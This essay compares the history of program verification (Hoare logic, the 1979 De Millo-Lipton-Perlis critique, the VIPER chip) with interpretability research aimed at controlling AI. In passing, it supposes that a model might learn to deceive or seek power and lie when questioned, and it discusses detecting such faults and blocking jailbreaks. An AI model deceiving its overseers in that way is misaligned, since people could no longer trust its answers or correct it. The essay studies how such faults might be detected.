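# Will understanding AI internals give control over AI? What the history of program verification suggests

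## Proving a program correct and understanding a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a precise written statement of what it should do. From the late 1960s, many computer scientists expected it to become the normal way to make software reliable. Interpretability is a much younger field that studies what trained neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, compute internally. Many of its researchers hope this knowledge will let people catch or prevent dangerous behaviour. Its most ambitious branch is mechanistic interpretability, which, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), aims to specify a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode, the mix of English and code in which programmers sketch an algorithm before coding it.

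Researchers in both fields hope that people who know exactly how a system works can predict what it will do and make sure it does nothing else. Software engineers have had more than fifty years to find out how far that is true of ordinary programs.

### What a proof about a program says

Most programmers check a program by running it on examples, and once it has worked on a reasonable variety of them, they believe it will always work. But a routine that takes ten 32-bit integers has 2³²⁰ possible inputs, and no test suite will ever cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A proof works from the text of the program instead and covers every input at once.

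*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the method to a talk Alan Turing gave in 1949. Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If only the final sum is written down, the checker has to redo the whole addition in one sitting because of the carries. If the column totals are written down too, the checker can verify each column separately. Turing therefore wanted programmers to supply assertions, which are statements about what is true of the machine's memory at chosen points in the run. Robert Floyd rediscovered the idea in 1967 and attached assertions to the arrows of flowcharts.

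Two years later the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, moved the method from flowcharts to program text and gave it the notation that computer scientists still use, with the brackets shifted. In the modern form it reads

{P} program {Q}

and means: if P is true before the program starts, then Q is true when it finishes. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is a true statement of this kind, where ":=" means "store the value on the right under the name on the left".

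Hoare then gave a rule for each way of building a program. Under the rule for assignment, whatever should hold of x after the step "x := f" must hold of f before it. The rule for sequences lets a prover chain two pieces together when the first piece's postcondition is the second piece's precondition. Both rules can be applied almost mechanically. Loops are harder because a loop may run any number of times. To prove anything about one, somebody has to think of a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each pass.

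### The largest of K numbers

A program that returns the largest number in a list a[1], a[2], …, a[K] has the precondition that K is at least 1, since an empty list has no largest member.

```
max := a[1]
i := 1
while i < K do
    i := i + 1
    if a[i] > max then max := a[i]
```

The variable i counts how many numbers the program has looked at so far. On the list 3, 8, 5, 8 the pair (i, max) goes through the values (1, 3), (2, 8), (3, 8) and (4, 8), and then the loop stops. One statement is true at each of these moments, and it is the invariant:

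max is the largest of the first i numbers, and 1 ≤ i ≤ K.

The proof has three steps. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012), which works through this program and twenty others, calls the first two initiation and consecution.

1. Initiation. Before the first pass i is 1 and max is a[1]. A single number is the largest of itself, and K is at least 1 by the precondition, so the invariant holds.
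2. Consecution. Suppose that the invariant holds and that i is still less than K, so the loop runs again. The program raises i by one, which leaves it no greater than K, and looks at one new number. If the new number beats max, it is now the largest so far and the program stores it. If not, the old max is still the largest. Either way the invariant holds again.
3. Exit. The loop stops only when i is no longer less than K. The invariant says that i is at most K, so i equals K, and "the largest of the first i numbers" has become "the largest of all K numbers".

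The argument holds for any value of K and any numbers, so the same three steps work whether the list has four numbers or four million.

Strictly, they show only that the answer is right if the program finishes. Hoare admitted this gap in his 1969 rules, and the worked example in that paper shows why it matters. The example divides x by y by subtracting y repeatedly until the remainder is smaller than y, and Hoare proved that the quotient and remainder are correct. If y = 0, the program keeps subtracting zero forever, but the theorem is still true because it covers only runs that finish. To prove that a program does finish, one can find a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever, a method Turing had already used. K − i works here because it drops by one on each pass and never goes below zero.

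Furia and colleagues remark that understanding a loop arguably means understanding its invariant. That seems right for this program. A reader who has grasped that max always holds the largest number seen so far knows why the program works, and is also most of the way to a proof. It is natural to hope that understanding a system will always bring a guarantee about its behavior in this way.

### The statement to prove against

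The word "largest" did a lot of quiet work in that proof. A machine cannot check a proof about "largest" until somebody has written down what it means, and the written version is the specification: the precise statement of required behaviour against which people prove a system. A first attempt might be

the result is at least as large as every number in the list.

The program above satisfies this. So does a program that adds up the absolute values of all the numbers and returns the total. A lecture slide from the University of Washington makes the point with two inputs, x and y, and the wrong program max := abs(x) + abs(y). For 3 and 4 it returns 7, which is indeed at least as large as both. A proof that this program meets the specification would contain no error, and the program would still be useless for its purpose. The specification needs a second clause:

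the result is equal to some number in the list.

The postcondition of the University at Buffalo's *array max*, a short teaching example, has two clauses, and only one value can satisfy both.

A program that overwrites the whole list with zeros and returns 0 would still meet this specification, because when it finishes, the result is at least as large as everything in the list and equal to something in it. To rule this program out, the specification has to require that the list be unchanged, or the programming language has to forbid the routine from changing it. Postconditions often need a way to refer to a variable's old value for this sort of reason.

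A program has functional correctness if it does exactly what its specification says on every permitted input. This is a weaker guarantee than the name suggests, because it depends entirely on the specification. The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, explains that the tool replaces the burden of writing code without bugs with the burden of writing annotations without bugs. This is often worthwhile because the annotations are shorter. But as Hoare (2009) notes in *Retrospective*, verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself.

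Everyone recognizes the right specification for finding the largest of K numbers once they see it, but the right specification is less obvious for programs that act on the world. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, imagines software that helps an airport control tower sequence landings. One kind of specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs. For example, the program must clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. Whether the program meets that specification is a purely mathematical question. Another kind requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, whether the pilots obey, and any aircraft not using the system. McCarthy thought mathematics could still handle such a specification, but proving it requires a mathematical theory of the pilots and aircraft as well as of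 the program. Much of what people want from AI systems, such as that they not deceive or injure anyone, looks like this second kind of specification.

### Refinement, proof assistants and the trusted base

Large systems are too complicated to prove correct in one step from the specification to the machine's instructions. Engineers instead describe the system at several levels of detail and prove that each description is a refinement of the more abstract one above it, meaning that it allows only behaviours that the abstract one allows. Suppose the abstract description is "return the position of a largest number". For the list 3, 8, 5, 8, that allows position 2 or position 4. A program that always returns the earliest such position, which is 2 here, is a refinement even though it makes a choice that the description left open. Any property that holds for every behaviour the abstract description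 allows also holds for the program, so engineers don't have to prove it again at the lower level.

Proofs of this sort are long. Hoare's proof for division, a program with two opening assignments and one short loop, took twelve numbered lines and used two lemmas, and Hoare called the exercise "excessively tedious". McCarthy recalled that from the beginning nobody expected people to check such proofs by hand. People now use proof assistants, software in which a person writes a proof and the machine checks every step. The best known are Isabelle, Rocq (known until recently as Coq) and Lean. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that makes the check easy to trust. The assistant may contain any amount of elaborate code to help people find proofs, but in the end it must produce a complete proof object. A small program called the kernel checks this object on its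 own, so only a bug in the kernel can let a false proof through.

Users therefore have to trust the kernel. It is part of the trusted base, which is everything that a proof assumes but does not prove. McCarthy listed the usual ways these assumptions can fail: the machine may break down, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions may be wrong, the proof checker may be faulty, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. Some assumptions are easy to overlook, such as what happens when an integer is too big for the fixed space a computer stores it in. Hoare described three things a machine might do when a sum grows too big: abandon the computation, keep the largest number it can hold, or wrap round to zero and carry on counting. His paper illustrates them with a toy machine whose only integers are 0, 1, 2 and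 3. If that machine wraps round, 3 + 3 is 2, and the wrong program from the lecture slide no longer meets even the weak specification it satisfied on paper.

Hoare hoped that proofs would eventually cover most of this list. Once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware design correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

### What is inside a neural network

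A neural network is also a program, but nobody writes it line by line. Engineers choose its general layout, called the architecture, and a training procedure then adjusts a huge number of values, called weights, until the network does well at its task. After training, the weights stay fixed. The network turns each input into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds these numbers using its weights, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they differ for every input.

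A very small network can compute the larger of two numbers, x and y. It takes x − y, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and adds y. For 8 and 3 this gives 5 + 3 = 8, and for 3 and 8 it gives 0 + 8 = 8. There are three weights: 1 for x and −1 for y in the subtraction, and 1 for the y added at the end. Anyone who looks at them for a minute can see why the network is right for every pair of numbers. (Researchers have since trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the largest-of-K task and proved bounds on its accuracy.)

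A language model has billions of weights, and a reader learns nothing from looking at them for a minute. The people who made the model can inspect every weight, and so can anyone else if the weights are published, as they are for many models. Hoare's paper opens with the claim that all the properties of a program can in principle be found from its text by deductive reasoning. The same is true of a network, because the weights and the rules of arithmetic determine what it computes on every possible input. But the weights contain nothing like the sentence "max is the largest of the first i numbers".

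Chris Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* explains the difficulty by comparison with reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled machine code alone. The weights correspond to the compiled code, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. A line such as y = x + 5 means little without knowing what x and y stand for, so the reverse engineer's central job is to work out which parts of memory hold which quantities. Interpretability researchers have to do the same with activations, but their job is harder because the compiled program was originally written by a person as source code, with names and comments. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that training goes straight from a goal to a set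 of weights, without any source code in between.

The counterpart of a variable in a neural network is a feature, a pattern of activity that corresponds to something a person can name. In the easy cases, a feature is represented by a single neuron, which is one number in the list of activations. Early researchers found neurons in image networks that responded to cars or to wheels. But most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated things, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. This is called superposition.

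To undo the jumble, researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and is trained to rebuild the original from that. Because it can use only a few entries at a time, it tends to settle on patterns that recur, and many of these make sense to people. Researchers, or another AI system when the work is done at scale, name an entry by looking at the passages of text that switch it on. One entry responded to literal or figurative hedging, another to genres of music that express discontent. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Dario Amodei reports that Anthropic, the AI company he leads, had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or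 more concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is one kind of replacement network, a more readable network that researchers train to imitate part of a model. Another kind, the transcoder, imitates what a component does to its input. The imitation is never perfect, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. Anyone who draws a conclusion about the model from the replacement network assumes that the match is good enough for that conclusion, so the replacement network is part of what verification researchers call the trusted base.

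A circuit is a group of features that act on one another to carry out one identifiable computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature sets off a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" sets off "Austin". Tracing a circuit is the closest anyone has come to reading a line of the missing source code. Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expects a model to have millions.

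It is also surprisingly hard to say what a feature is, as Olah grants. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", but a definition limited to things people can name leaves out whatever the network detects that people have not noticed. There is therefore no agreed standard for when a list of features is complete, whereas the two clauses about the largest number either determine the answer or do not.

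### Two promises

In 1969 Hoare argued for proving programs correct largely on grounds of cost. Programmers often spent more than half of a project's time on testing, and counting the cost of machine time, removing errors took two thirds of the budget or more. Errors found after delivery could cost even more, and for some programs the damage could be incalculable: "a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building, a crashed aeroplane, or a world war". Proofs would also serve as documentation and show in advance where a program depended on the quirks of one machine. Hoare predicted that "the practical advantages of program proving will eventually outweigh the difficulties", but acknowledged that proving would be hard even for very able programmers and might work only for quite simple designs, since "reliability can be purchased only at the price of simplicity". Hoare then saw proof as a successor to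 testing, but withdrew that position forty years later.

Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI arise because people do not understand how their own AI systems work. A model might learn to deceive, for example, and questioning it would be a poor way to find out because it could lie. Amodei proposes an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults, and would "bet strongly" on reaching it within five to ten years. Anthropic set itself a nearer goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which was weeks away as of December 2026. Amodei considered the work urgent, expecting that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027.

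Hoare made a stronger promise than Amodei does. He offered near certainty about programs simple enough to prove correct, while Amodei offers a good diagnosis of systems that nobody designed to be simple. The medical comparison is apt because doctors find scans very useful but do not treat a clear scan as proof of health.

### What "control" can mean

The difference matters because people who say that understanding will bring control may have any of four things in mind.

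They may mean detecting a fault. Anthropic's 2027 goal is of this sort, and the words "reliably" and "most" in it are both important. A scan that finds 99 of 100 known faults is excellent, but a model in which it finds nothing may still have faults.

Understanding can also mean being able to predict what a system will do on inputs that nobody has tried. The invariant makes this possible for every input to the program that finds the largest of K numbers. The Dallas circuit supports more limited predictions. If it works as described, the model should also answer "Austin" when the question names another Texan city that the model associates with Texas, and a researcher can check this. The circuit alone doesn't show whether the prediction would hold for questions written in verse or designed to confuse.

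Control can also mean changing behaviour. Researchers can turn a feature up or down while the model runs, which is called steering. Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", kept bringing up the bridge in conversations about other things. Steering does not require much understanding of the model, though, and researchers can change one behaviour with little idea what else the change will do.

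The most demanding meaning is ruling behaviour out. This takes a guarantee, which is a proved statement that holds for every input in a stated set, under stated assumptions. The three-step proof guarantees that the program never finishes with the wrong answer on any list. In his essay, Amodei suggests something similar, that people who could look inside models might manage to "systematically block all jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. Blocking all jailbreaks would require a specification of what counts as one and an argument that covers prompts nobody has yet written.

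In the program for the largest of K numbers, one short sentence about a loop explains how the program works and is the basis for proving it correct, and the other kinds of control then take little extra work. Whether this holds for systems of useful size is an empirical question. For a verified kernel or compiler, or a language model with some of its circuits traced, we can ask which of the four kinds of control people gained from knowing how the system works, against what specification, under what assumptions, and with how much labour.

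## The 1979 argument that program proofs would fail

Ten years after Hoare's paper, the same journal published the best-known attack on proving programs correct, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). All three were American computer scientists, and Alan Perlis had won the first Turing Award, the field's highest prize. They accepted that people can prove things about small algorithms but denied that proofs would ever make anyone more confident in a real program.

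The dispute had started two years earlier with a conference version of the paper, which called verification "bound to fail in its primary purpose". Edsger Dijkstra, a prominent defender of proofs, replied in 1978 with "A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages", according to Communications of the ACM's *The Proof of Correctness Wars*. Readers sent in many letters about the 1979 version, and most of those in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* praised it. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University wrote the most thorough reply there, in seventeen numbered points.

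### Why people believe theorems

Verifiers wanted programming to become more like mathematics. De Millo and colleagues thought verifiers had misunderstood how mathematics works, because a written proof does not settle whether a theorem is true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. In a more recent case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof. Opinion shifted towards the Americans only when a third group produced another proof that supported the American result.

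On this account, confidence in a proof comes from what people do with it after it is written. Mathematicians explain it to colleagues, referees read it, and readers restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. This process is likely to expose a false theorem. Program proofs would never go through it, because they are "long and involved but shallow". The proof of even a tiny program could run to dozens of pages without one idea that anybody would want to repeat, so people would have to accept it on blind faith or not at all.

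In another of the letters, Leslie Lamport objected to the idea that "a general election" should settle whether a theorem is correct. Lamport's point, that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, does not address De Millo and colleagues' question of how people find out whether it does. Lamport was not really attempting a rebuttal, as a later note on Communications of the ACM's *Letter to the Editor* (1979) explains. The issue that published the paper also contained the journal's rules for publishing algorithms, which covered Fortran dialects and indentation but did not require any argument that the program worked. Lamport wanted programmers to have to convince their readers, as mathematicians do, which is close to the standard that De Millo and colleagues themselves recommended.

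Maurer disputed the claim that nobody would ever bother a colleague with a program proof, and told a story about one. A fellow researcher could not work out why a certain sorting program always finishes. The program compares neighbouring numbers and moves forward while they are in order. When two are in the wrong order it swaps them and steps back one place, unless it is already at the start, in which case it moves forward. Its position, I, therefore wanders up and down, and the distance to the end of the list does not fall on every pass. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when the answer came, and rushed back to deliver it. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list, neighbours or not, that are in the wrong order. For a list of K numbers, the quantity

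2U − I + K − 1

falls on every pass. A step forward without a swap raises I by one, so the quantity drops by one. A swap followed by a step back lowers both U and I by one, so it drops by 2 − 1 = 1. A swap at the start lowers U by one and raises I by one, so it drops by three. On the list 3, 1, 2 the quantity goes 5, 2, 1, 0, and then the program stops.

It is a nice proof, and De Millo and colleagues replied that this was exactly their point. Maurer could think about an eleven-line sorting program on the drive home because it was short, clean and interesting. De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone would do the same for a report-writing program buried in a company's accounting package, and they seem to have been right.

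### Letting a machine read the proof

Maurer had a better reply, arguing that nobody needs to read the proofs. People trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. This answers the argument because it offers a source of confidence other than human readers.

De Millo and colleagues thought automatic verifiers were out of the question. They cited a result that a computer able to decide the truth of any formula of up to about a thousand bits in a certain simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of a proton. Maurer replied that it can be possible to settle a particular statement without being able to settle every one, and that a verifier can be useful even if it needs help finding proofs, because the programmer can supply much of the information.

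Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. De Millo and colleagues had cited *Principia Mathematica*, the early twentieth-century attempt to derive mathematics from logic, to show that full formality is hopeless in practice. Maurer estimated that a computer running a million instructions per second could check the book's 1,907 pages in less than two hours, assuming 35 lines a page and 100,000 instructions a line.

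People also need a reason to trust the checker. Another correspondent, Harvey Abramson, asked whether anybody would believe a verifier that had verified itself. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described offers a good answer. The kernel of a modern proof assistant is small enough to read, and everyone who uses the assistant relies on it, so the checker can go through that process even if the proofs it checks cannot. People still have to read the checker and the statement of the theorem, and they will have to do the same for AI-written proofs that nobody has read.

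Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, distinguished between a proof as a message that explains why something is true and a proof as a certificate that it is true. People can keep the explaining and leave the certifying to a machine. By then mathematicians had machine-checked proofs of several major theorems, including the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove. Referees had also spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and concluded that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to have a machine check it.

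These cases refute the idea that only human readers can create confidence in a long proof. They do not show that it is possible to prove a large program correct. Asperti and colleagues note that the formal proofs, at 30,000 to 75,000 lines, were still of negligible complexity compared with a modern operating system.

In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) looked back on the paper with what he called mixed feelings, but still held that proofs must explain. His example is Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. Several mathematicians understood it within days, and within a week some of them had worked with Viazovska to extend it to twenty-four dimensions. Hales's proof inspired nothing similar. This is a good account of what mathematicians value, but it does not address the original question about programs. An airline that buys an autopilot wants to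 know that it works, and does not need the proof to lead to new mathematics.

The distinction between a certificate and an explanation matters to whether understanding a system will bring control over it. People can have a certified guarantee about a program they do not understand, and they can also accept an explanation that is wrong, as they accepted Kempe's for eleven years.

### From a wish to a specification

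De Millo and colleagues also raised what they called a fundamental logical objection. People's requirements for a program start out informal, while the program itself is formal. The step from one to the other must be informal, because a proof can only relate formal statements to each other. They said they would not reject verification on this ground alone, and only wondered what people who believed in complete rigour thought of it.

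Maurer accepted the point, saying that most verifiers, Maurer included, had long overlooked it. Programmers can prove that a program meets its specification, but "we have no way of proving what users want". A verified billing program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out. Maurer still thought it was worth proving that programs meet their specifications.

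Another correspondent, Richard Hill, cited a survey of 69 data-processing departments, which spent 48% of their staff time maintaining and enhancing existing software. Only 17% of that time, or about 8% of all staff time, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging. A much larger share went on changes users asked for. These figures leave out testing before delivery, where Hoare had expected proof to save the most money, but they suggest that a program that met its specification perfectly would still have needed a lot of work.

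Real specifications are also long. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specification of a compiler or operating system filled volumes that nobody believed to be complete. Joshua Turner, in another of the letters, argued that writing a specification for a machine is just more programming, so a verifier could only show that two programs agree. This is too strong for the program that finds the largest of K numbers, because its specification describes the answer without describing how to find it, and is easier to get right than the loop. Turner's argument is more convincing for a payroll with 3,000 rates, where the specification can hardly be much shorter than the program.

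Asperti and colleagues offer a more technical reply, based on a correspondence in logic that treats a specification as a type and a program as a proof. Verifying the program then amounts to type checking, the routine test that compilers already use to catch mismatched kinds of data. The approach is elegant and has led to useful tools, but a type can misstate what the user wanted just as easily as a formula can. They answer the objection itself only by repeating Maurer's distinction. Forty years later, Lipton was still asking, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" At a 2021 discussion reported by Bill (2021) in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, Lipton described a program that had been correctly proved to meet its specification, but it turned out that every program met that specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI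 to automate the proofs, which would make the specification the main difficulty.

De Millo and colleagues also worried that specifications change during development. Proving that a program meets its specification is a useful check only if the two come from independent sources. In practice, when a program fails, people revise either the program or the specification in light of the other. Suppose somebody tries to prove that the program that adds up absolute values returns the largest number in a list. The proof fails at the clause "the result is equal to some number in the list". If the programmer decides that this clause was too strict and deletes it, the proof succeeds even though the program still doesn't find the largest number.

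Maurer replied that the mathematical part is necessary even if the informal part is hard. That is true, but it does not address the worry about how strong the evidence is when a program and its specification agree. That worry applies to fewer cases than De Millo and colleagues suggested. If a proof fails and the programmer fixes the program without changing the specification, verification has worked as intended. The harm comes when the programmer weakens the specification to fit the program, and a reviewer who sees both versions of the specification can catch that.

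### Large programs and changing programs

In 1979, verifiers had proofs of small algorithms and could argue that, because large systems consist of small algorithms, a large proof would be the sum of many small ones. De Millo and colleagues accepted the small proofs but denied that production software is made of small algorithms. They wrote that looking after one sleeping child for an hour does not scale up to raising a family of ten. By one estimate, more than half the code in a real system consisted of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition. Nobody had yet verified a working system, not even "a Cobol system that prints real checks".

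Maurer's answer relied on subroutines, the separately written pieces that a main program calls. Once someone has proved that a subroutine's postcondition holds after it runs whenever its precondition held before, the proof of the main program can use those two statements and ignore the subroutine's code. A main program with n subroutines therefore needs n + 1 proofs. This answers the logical claim that a large proof cannot be a sum of small ones, at least where programs pass data to their subroutines in simple ways. It leaves open who would write the specifications for all the pieces, and who would pay. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000 and admitted that this was not cost-effective. He wrote that verification had gone from being impossible to being "merely hideously expensive". De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence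 that verification worked as well as even ad hoc testing, and Maurer's letter had not supplied any.

Their argument that verification would not scale also relied on the fact that programs change. Every programmer knows that altering one line can wreck a large system in ways nobody foresaw. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof of one program might not carry over to another that differed by a single line. A researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program that didn't change, but real software is constantly modified.

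Maurer called this one of the paper's most important fallacies. A careless change to a correct program can certainly make it wrong, and then no proof exists. But someone who changes the program carefully and knows why the change works can keep most of the old proof, because the untouched subroutines still meet their specifications. Maurer expected the change to the proof to be bigger than the change to the program, "but not that much bigger", though he gave no measurements.

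### The word "VERIFIED"

De Millo and colleagues next imagined that all these difficulties had been solved. A programmer gives a 300-line program to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program is formally correct, but not the limits within which it will work or what happens beyond them. Worse, people who believe that a structure cannot fail tend to remove its safety margins, so that when it does fail the failure is massive, which the paper calls the Titanic effect. Its evidence was a remark by the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, that they had made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs because verified programs should not have any.

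Maurer pointed out that a verifier reports more than one word. It lists what the proof assumes about the input and what it establishes about the output, so the limits are there to read, and a program can test whether its input lies within them. This disposes of the claim that the programmer cannot know the limits. It does nothing about overconfidence, which depends on whether people read the assumptions and what they do afterwards. (Whether a proof can promise anything at all about a physical machine is a separate question, which the philosopher James Fetzer raised in 1988.)

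### Six predictions

Each argument De Millo and colleagues made implies a prediction that later events could confirm or refute, although they did not present their case as a list of forecasts.

1. People will have no good reason to trust a proof about a program if nobody has read the proof. A system with a machine-checked proof that stood up to determined attempts to break it would count against this.
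2. Complete formal specifications of real systems will remain out of reach, and those that people do write will contain mistakes that no proof can catch.
3. Developers will adjust specifications to fit their programs, so that proofs seldom expose real errors. A project in which the attempt at proof turned up many faults in the program would count against this.
4. Nobody will prove the functional correctness of a system that does real work. One clear example, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel may provide, would refute it.
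5. Changing a verified program will take about as much proof work as verifying it from scratch. Records of hours spent can test this.
6. Teams with a proof will drop other safeguards, and verified systems will fail badly when they fail.

Later verdicts on the paper differ partly because people have judged different predictions. Asperti and colleagues considered its forecasts "largely refuted", and pointed to verified compilers and parts of operating systems, which bear on the fourth prediction. Vardi's January 2010 editorial, *More Debate, Please!*, called the paper "rather misguided" and cited the success of model checking, an automatic technique that searches through a system's possible states. That success is evidence against the claim that automatic verification was out of the question, but has little bearing on specifications or overconfidence. Donaldson (2010) thought De Millo and colleagues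 had not been wrong, and that the goals of verification had since changed.

In a letter replying to Vardi, printed in Communications of the ACM's *Too Much Debate?*, De Millo and Lipton stood by "two major predictions": that formally specifying real systems would remain impossibly difficult, and that "human-written proofs of real systems" would not work. In support of the first, they asked where the formal specification of Windows 7 was. The second is narrower than what they had published in 1979. The paper can fairly be held to the wider claim, since its abstract refers to formal verifications "no matter how obtained" and its text asserts the "basic impossibility" of verifying any system large and flexible enough for real-world tasks.

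According to Bill, the paper led to cuts in funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field. He later agreed that it may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. The scarcity of verified software in the following years is therefore weak evidence that verification could not work.

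## The VIPER microprocessor and what a proof can promise about a machine

In 1979 De Millo and colleagues could say that nobody had verified a working system, but by the end of 1987 customers could buy a microprocessor whose sellers advertised a mathematical proof of its design. A team of three led by John Cullyer had designed VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory in Malvern. The team meant the chip for work where a fault could kill people, such as civil aviation and nuclear power station control.

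The designers kept VIPER simple so that people could reason about it. It has a minimal set of instructions, does not let outside devices interrupt a program in the usual way, and stops if it detects an error in its state. But a direct proof that its logic gates carry out its instructions correctly was out of reach in the 1980s, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), a sociologist's study that includes a history of the project. The team therefore described the chip at four levels of detail and planned to link them by proof, one step at a time.

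| Level | What it describes | Proved to match level A by 1989? |
|---|---|---|
| A: top-level specification | How each instruction changes the memory and the registers that programmers can see | (This is the specification) |
| B: major-state machine | The sequence of steps that carries out each instruction | Yes |
| C: block model | The main components and the connections between them | Partly |
| D: gate-level design | The logic gates, in enough detail to control the equipment used in making the chip | No |

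### What Cohn proved

Cullyer had spent three weeks writing a pencil-and-paper proof that level B does what level A requires. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, repeated the proof under contract in a proof assistant called HOL. Her version took six person-months to set up and ran to more than a million inference steps.

Cohn (1989) explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* how little this proof established by itself. Levels A and B used the same expression for the arithmetic-logic unit, the part of a processor that adds, compares and shifts numbers, so the proof never had to work out what the unit computes. It would have succeeded even for a chip that computed 2 + 2 as 5. The proof showed only that the steps at level B happen in the right order and together produce the right overall effect, whatever the unit computes.

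Level C does describe the arithmetic, but Cohn received it partly as a diagram. The text defined what each component computes, and only the diagram showed how the components connect. She had to turn the diagram into formulas, partly by guessing from matching line names, and in her first attempt she swapped two names. She derived plausible-looking results from the faulty version and discovered the mistake late in the proof, not through any systematic check. The designers caught another of her errors when some results looked wrong to them.

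Cohn then worked out what every instruction does to the registers at level C. Her last task was to compare those results with level A, but she never finished. By May 1988 the partial proof had more than seven million steps, and she had concluded that the rest would take a great deal more work for a "dwindling research interest". Her results also assumed that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out mechanism never triggers. She had little choice, because level A doesn't cover resets or time-outs, so even a complete proof would not have ruled out a chip that resets wrongly.

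The laboratory checked the gates at level D against level C by simulating them case by case, a method the team called "intelligent exhaustion". Nobody attempted a formal proof of the gates.

The attempt at proof exposed minor errors in the descriptions at levels A and B, but none appeared in the manufactured chips. The chips were already in production when Cohn began, and she thought the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. This weakens the case for the proof, because a correction to the verified description could also fail to reach the chip. *VIPER project*, a retrospective in NASA's archive, reports that most of the problems arose in translating between languages, such as between the English description and the HOL version.

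### The claim and the lawsuit

In its own account, from the end of 1986, the laboratory said its team had used formal methods "to prove that gate-level realizations conform to this top-level specification", but the same paper made clear that part of the chain was still unfinished. Descriptions of the chip soon dropped that qualification. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and a brochure from December 1987 offered a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cohn objected in print that nobody had obtained a formal proof at or near the gate level. She guessed that a design verified only this far did not yet seem "significantly safer than using any other design".

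NASA commissioned an independent assessment from Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt of Computational Logic, a Texas company that was developing its own verified processor. Their *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* (1991) found insufficient evidence for the claim about the gates. They accepted only Cohn's link between levels A and B as a formal proof. The simulation relied on a translation of the specification into another language, and nobody had proved the translation correct or shown that the cases covered every possibility. Cullyer read a draft in 1989 and repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin.

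Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had licensed VIPER technology from the Ministry of Defence. Sales were poor. Customers preferred familiar processors whose bugs they already knew, and VIPER was too simple and slow for many uses. By January 1991, one defence project had adopted it, and its only civil use was in signals at automated railway crossings in Australia. That month Charter took the ministry to the High Court, and one of its complaints was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by saying its design was proved. This was awkward for Charter, because the 1987 brochure was its own. The ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing. If the case had been heard, a judge would have had to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court might soon have to do this.

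Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, later defended the claim with an argument similar to the 1979 critique. He argued that if only formal derivations count as proofs, most of mathematics is unproven, and he thought informal proofs were good enough for engineers too. This is a reasonable view of proof, but it does not justify the claim about VIPER's gates, because even an informal proof by cases has to show that the list of cases is complete. Brock and Hunt found that nobody had shown this.

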